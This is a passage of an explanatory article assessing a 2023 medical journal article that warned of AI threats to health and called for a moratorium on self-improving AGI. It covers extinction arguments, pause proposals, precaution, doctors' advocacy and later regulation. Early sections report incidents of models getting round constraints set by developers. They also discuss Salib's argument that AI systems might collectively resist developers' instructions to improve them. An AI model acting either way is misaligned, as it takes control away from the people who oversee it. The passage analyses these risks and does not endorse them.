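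These incidents confirm that models sometimes bypass their constraints, even those set by a careful developer, which is half of the third premise. The other half, about a machine forming its own purposes, remains unconfirmed. A model that gets round a block to complete an assigned task resembles the game-playing programs more than a machine with its own plans. Anthropic could also still cut off access, which the machine in the article's scenario would have to prevent.

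The fourth premise has similarly uneven support. Developers connected these models to the internet to make them more useful, and companies will probably give future systems more access for the same reason. But causing extinction would be far harder than misusing a website. A machine would have to reach people in every country, or destroy something they all need, and keep going while they tried to stop it. No incident so far comes close. This is only limited reassurance, because a more capable system that misused its access in the same way could do more damage before anyone noticed.

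### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Salib accepts that a highly capable AI could endanger humans, but argues that the same reasoning gives an AI reason not to improve itself. An AI that builds a more capable successor can't be sure that the successor will pursue the original AI's goals. He writes that an AI would "fear" this, but means only that it would act as if it did.

In Salib's example, a paper clip machine builds a more powerful machine to collect steel, and the new machine starts dismantling the hardware that the first one runs on. Giving the new machine the same goal may not help. If that goal gives each machine credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal. Salib considers ways around this, such as two systems that share a single goal or one machine that edits its own code, but thinks most of the difficulty remains.

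Much then depends on the order in which an AI gains its abilities. If it can improve itself before it can recognise the danger, it will probably go ahead. If it recognises the danger but can't yet make a successor share its goals, it has reason to wait. Salib thinks waiting is more likely, because roughly human intelligence is enough to see the problem, but humans have not solved it. He predicts that progress will plateau for a time near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

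AI systems that don't want to be improved may be improved anyway, because AI companies decide whether to build a better model, and their existing models already help when engineers tell them to. Salib answers that AI systems could collectively resist, since research in game theory suggests that they may find cooperation easier than humans do. But systems that jointly refused their developers' instructions would already be partly out of human control. His argument gives some reason to think runaway self-improvement is less likely, but much less reason to feel safe, and he acknowledges that AI could still hack, deceive people or control weapons without improving itself.

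### Present harms and talk of extinction

Another objection is that dramatic talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue this in *AI and the falling sky*. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders, who profit from AI, lead the public debate about its ethics, and they note that forecasters have accident statistics for asteroid strikes but not for AI extinction. A BMJ blog post makes the same case about present harms with a sarcastic question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints about the neglect of discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

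This criticism mostly does not apply to the 2023 article. Its authors did not come from the technology industry, and three of the four main threats it describes involve existing kinds of AI. Jecker and colleagues themselves want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, which is close to what the article did.

The objection fits the news coverage much better. BMJ Group put "existential threat to humanity" directly under its headline. Wombatech went further and presented surveillance, autonomous weapons and job loss as "three ways in which the tech could wipe out humans", though the article had described them as threats to health. A reader who relied on that report might dismiss the warning about unemployment as absurd, since losing a job doesn't wipe out the species.

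Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to test whether such coverage makes people care less about present harms. Headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a headline, not how legislators divide their time or funders their money, where attention to one danger can more easily come at the expense of another.

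## The call for a moratorium and the role of doctors

### What the authors asked for

Publicists and reporters exaggerated the article's main proposal, as they had its warning. In their abstract, McCoy and colleagues asked for "a moratorium on the development of self-improving AGI". The halt should end once effective regulation is in place, according to a sentence from the article quoted in Digital Trends. The proposed moratorium therefore had no fixed length and covered only self-improving AGI, which nobody had yet built.

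BMJ Group announced a much broader call, for "a moratorium on AI research". Taken literally, that would stop a hospital team from training a program to read mammograms. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian report, opened with a call to halt all AGI, whether self-improving or not. McCoy's own remarks were less precise than his article. Advisory Board quotes him as saying that "a moratorium is needed" until adequate legal and regulatory safeguards exist. The quote comes after a remark about the medical and care sector, so a reader could easily think he wanted to halt medical AI.

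The authors wrote that they were echoing earlier calls, but the best known of these, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), asked for something different. Elon Musk and 27,564 other people had signed it by 5 May. The letter used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as its yardstick.

| | The article | The press release | The March 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
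| What should stop | Development of self-improving AGI | AI research | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long | No fixed length | No fixed length | At least six months |
| What should happen first | Effective regulation | Proper regulation of AI's development and use | No condition, but labs and outside experts should use the time to write safety rules |

Training a bigger version of GPT-4 by ordinary methods would break the letter's pause but probably not the article's moratorium. Work on a small program that rewrites itself, as a step towards AGI, might break only the moratorium.

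The letter's signatories also addressed the AI companies first and wanted governments to step in only if the companies did not stop quickly. McCoy looked to governments from the start, telling SBS News that "we really need an international treaty". This suggests that he would not have considered a good law in one country enough to end the halt. A six-month pause has a fixed end date, whereas people can disagree for decades about whether regulation is effective.

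### What counts as self-improving

The term "self-improving AGI" is hard to apply. Suppose an engineer asks a model to write part of the program that will train the next model. A strict regulator could forbid this because the first model has helped to build its successor, but AI companies already work this way every day, and the ban would halt most of their engineering. A lenient regulator would treat the model as a tool. Programmers have long used compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, to build better compilers, and this is not considered a runaway process.

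A harder case is a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents propose changes to a model, test them overnight and keep whatever works. A person chooses the goal and reads a summary in the morning. This is much closer to what the authors feared, but the agents may be looking for ways to make the model more honest, and banning the method would stop that research too.

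Human approval alone isn't enough either. Suppose AI agents design each training run and an engineer must approve it. If the agents submit 200 changes a day and she works eight hours, she has less than two and a half minutes to review each one. Her approval is a real check only if she can understand a proposal and has the time and authority to reject it.

A regulator would therefore have to define at least two thresholds. The threshold for generality would specify which tasks a system must manage and how well. The most natural measure for the self-improvement threshold is how much AI speeds up AI research. If a team needs 12 months to reach a target without AI and 8 months with it, the work goes 1.5 times as fast. The law could require a halt when AI makes research three times as fast, for example. But the company holds the records, and soon there will be no team working without AI to compare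 against.

Computing power is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold measures the size of a training run, not who or what designed it, and a system that improved itself by finding more efficient methods could stay below it.

The more serious problem is when the moratorium would take effect. If it applies only once a machine is a self-improving AGI, it comes too late to prevent one. Applying it to every step on the way would cover ordinary work on today's models, which would bring the article's narrow wording much closer in meaning to BMJ Group's broad wording.

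### The case for precaution

The authors wanted doctors to engage in "evidence-based advocacy" that was also "rooted in the precautionary principle". These aims are in tension because the principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. They are compatible if evidence is used to show that a harm is plausible and severe, and the principle is used to decide how to act despite the remaining doubt.

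The precautionary principle comes in different strengths. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures to prevent potentially serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version requires developers to prove safety first, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. The March letter's signatories wanted one of the strongest versions, with safety protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The article's moratorium falls between the mild and strong versions because it would end once rules existed, even if no one had proved a particular machine safe.

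The best reason to apply the principle here is that nobody can learn from an extinction. Medicine usually improves by studying failures, such as a drug that harms some patients before regulators withdraw it. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, a special issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, writes that extinction, unlike some diseases, cannot be cured after it happens.

Delay can also kill people, as Ray Kurzweil's point about AI's medical benefits implies. If a halted system would have found a new antibiotic, patients die of infections it could have treated. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Counting only people alive today, a halt saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than this:

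break-even cut in risk = lives AI would save each year × years of delay ÷ people alive

Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and the halt lasts two years. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would have to lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, to break even. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres cites, puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI within a century at about 1 in 10. On that estimate, a two-year halt would have to remove only one four-hundredth of the danger. But if AI would save 10 million lives a year and the halt lasts 20 years, it would have to remove a quarter of the danger. All these inputs are guesses, but they show why an open-ended moratorium needs a much stronger defence than a six-month pause.

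The case for a moratorium depends on whether it would reduce the danger, as well as on how large the danger is. A moratorium could increase the danger if careful companies observed it while careless ones carried on.

Philosophers disagree about whether to count only the living. Kellis and Torres describe two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion, in which the same catastrophe kills 10 billion, leaving survivors only in the first. On what they call the equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, while on the further-loss view the second is far worse because it also prevents all future lives and achievements. Anyone who holds the further-loss view will accept a longer delay for a smaller cut in risk. Kellis and Torres warn that some versions of this view could lead health workers to neglect today's patients. Doctors don't need the further-loss view to support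 the moratorium, since the deaths of 8 billion people are bad enough.

Supporters of the moratorium can reply to Kurzweil that, as the article words it, it would leave most medical AI alone. The systems Armitage lists, which detect breast cancer, melanoma and diabetic eye disease, are all narrow AI. This reply is good for existing tools but weaker for future ones, because researchers increasingly use general models to look for treatments, and the most valuable discoveries might come from the systems that a halt would delay. The reply also does not defend the moratorium as BMJ Group announced it.

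### What doctors knew about nuclear war

The authors modelled their medical advocacy on IPPNW, the doctors' organisation to which two of them belonged. Becker's Hospital Review quotes them as saying that IPPNW won its Nobel Prize because it assembled "principled, authoritative and evidence-based arguments", and that "we must do the same with AI".

The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeniy Chazov founded IPPNW with several colleagues in 1980. They drew on an older tradition that included the St Louis Baby Tooth Survey, which began in the late 1950s and in which researchers found radioactive strontium-90 from weapons tests in children's teeth. According to Lee and colleagues, that finding and doctors' campaigning helped persuade President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty that ended above-ground tests by its members. Lee and colleagues also credit IPPNW with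 a role in the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987. Reagan and Gorbachev also had many other reasons to sign that treaty, and one of the paper's four authors belongs to IPPNW.

These doctors had evidence from real patients. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 210,000 people in the short term, and survivors later developed leukaemia, heart disease and other illnesses. The doctors could describe the burns and radiation sickness, and explain why hospitals wouldn't cope. They had no special knowledge of how likely a war was, but nobody doubted that the weapons existed or worked.

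With AGI, the disputed questions come earlier: whether anyone can build it, whether it would escape control, and what it would do then. Medical training doesn't help answer any of them. Lee and colleagues recall that in 2018 the National Rifle Association told American doctors who spoke about gun violence to "stay in their lane". Doctors who treat gunshot wounds replied that gun violence was their lane. No doctor has yet treated a patient injured by AGI, so doctors can't give the same reply about it, though they can about the article's other threats. They can record injuries from drones or follow the health of people who lose their jobs to software, which would be the closest equivalent to collecting baby teeth.

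The two campaigns also differ because doctors gained nothing from nuclear weapons, whereas many of them want what AI offers. The authors conceded that "parts of our community espouse the benefits of AI". This makes a united profession less likely, but it could also make a warning more credible, because it would come from people with something to lose.

### Trust and networks

Armitage argues that health professionals still bring high public trust, practice in explaining risk and worldwide networks. IPPNW has member organisations in 56 countries, according to its *Vital Signs* (2025). The World Health Professions Alliance claims to represent 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists in its *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026). In the 1980s such networks let American and Soviet doctors talk when their governments barely did, and Chinese and American doctors could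 try to talk about AI in the same way.

Patients trust a doctor's diagnosis because she has the training and sees the results. That trust is harder to extend to forecasts about AI, where doctors have neither advantage. If doctors endorse a forecast that turns out to be wrong, people may trust them less during the next vaccination campaign. One way to reduce this risk is for doctors to keep to questions they can study.

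The World Health Organization (WHO) set a precedent when it formed a committee of scientists and health experts on the effects of nuclear war. Abbasi (2025), in *Ending Nuclear Weapons, Before They End Us*, calls the committee's reports authoritative and influential. WHO's mandate for this work lapsed in 2020. In 2025 its member states voted overwhelmingly to update the reports by 2029, according to AAFP's *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race*. A similar committee on AI could give doctors a shared account of the evidence on surveillance, weapons and unemployment, though on AGI it would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another.

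It's also doubtful that the moratorium needed more public persuasion. Common Dreams reported a poll from the week the article appeared, in which more than half of American voters wanted to slow AI progress and 62% supported a federal agency to regulate it. Companies and governments continued anyway, because each feared falling behind the others. The authors saw this obstacle and called for international cooperation, decisions free of lobbying by powerful interests, and an end to the AI "arms race".

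### Laws and pause proposals since 2023

The six months proposed in the March letter passed without a general moratorium, and companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later in May 2023, technology leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it included no call to stop AI development.

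The European Union has gone furthest towards the regulation proposed in the article. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, which overlap with the article's first threat. The Act does not cover military systems, and governments were still discussing autonomous weapons separately at the United Nations. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, two years before the article was published.

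On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. It is debatable whether these powers satisfy the article's condition of effective regulation. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers companies' internal testing, according to The Next Web (October 2026) in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Commission may have little say over exactly the kind of model that prompted the article's concern, one that a company never sells and uses only to build the next model.

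The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is the closest successor to the article's moratorium. It called for a ban on developing machines that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and tens of thousands of others signed. The statement refers only to what a machine can do, so it doesn't have to define self-improvement. Its condition for lifting the ban is also harder to meet than the article's, because a government can pass a law much faster than scientists can reach a consensus.

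International action has been milder. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera (November 2026) in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework would be close to what McCoy wanted in 2023.

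### The response in medicine

Doctors were slow to take up the article's warning about AGI. Two years later, Armitage (2025) complained in his essay *Artificial general intelligence* that health professionals had given the subject "almost no regard". His longer paper that September proposed a coalition modelled on IPPNW, nearly the same idea that McCoy and colleagues had put forward. It cited 52 works but none of theirs, so he may have reached the idea independently.

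Kellis, a medical student, cites the article in an AMA Journal of Ethics paper that argues for a new medical specialty called "extinction medicine". Kellis uses it as one of the sources for a claim that new technologies could produce deadlier weapons, not to support a moratorium. Practitioners of extinction medicine would study threats to the species, plan for disasters and advise on policy. Kellis points out that a surgeon trains for nearly a decade, while people who set out to protect humanity from extinction need no training at all. The comparison is limited because surgeons learn from thousands of operations, and extinction medicine would have no cases to learn from.

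The large medical bodies have mostly limited themselves to AI in health care. In October 2025 the World Medical Association adopted a policy on AI in medical care, and its *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration* emphasises that AI should support doctors' judgement, not replace it. The World Health Professions Alliance's statement of May 2026 also dealt with data and AI in the health sector.

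IPPNW itself has concentrated on the links between AI and nuclear weapons, its longstanding subject. It set up a working group in October 2025, and in *Nuclear Weapons and AI* it demands that the nine nuclear powers keep AI out of the command and control of their weapons and that nobody treat nuclear power as the answer to AI's energy needs. Neither demand is for a moratorium on AGI. Ruth Mitchell, who co-wrote the BMJ Global Health article, had spoken alongside Hinton at an IPPNW webinar on AI and nuclear weapons that January. In July 2026 IPPNW helped bring together more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and others near Rome to discuss the same danger, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). The assembly called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons.

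The article's influence is clearest in Armitage's campaign of September 2026. By then he was citing the article, which he had not cited a year earlier.
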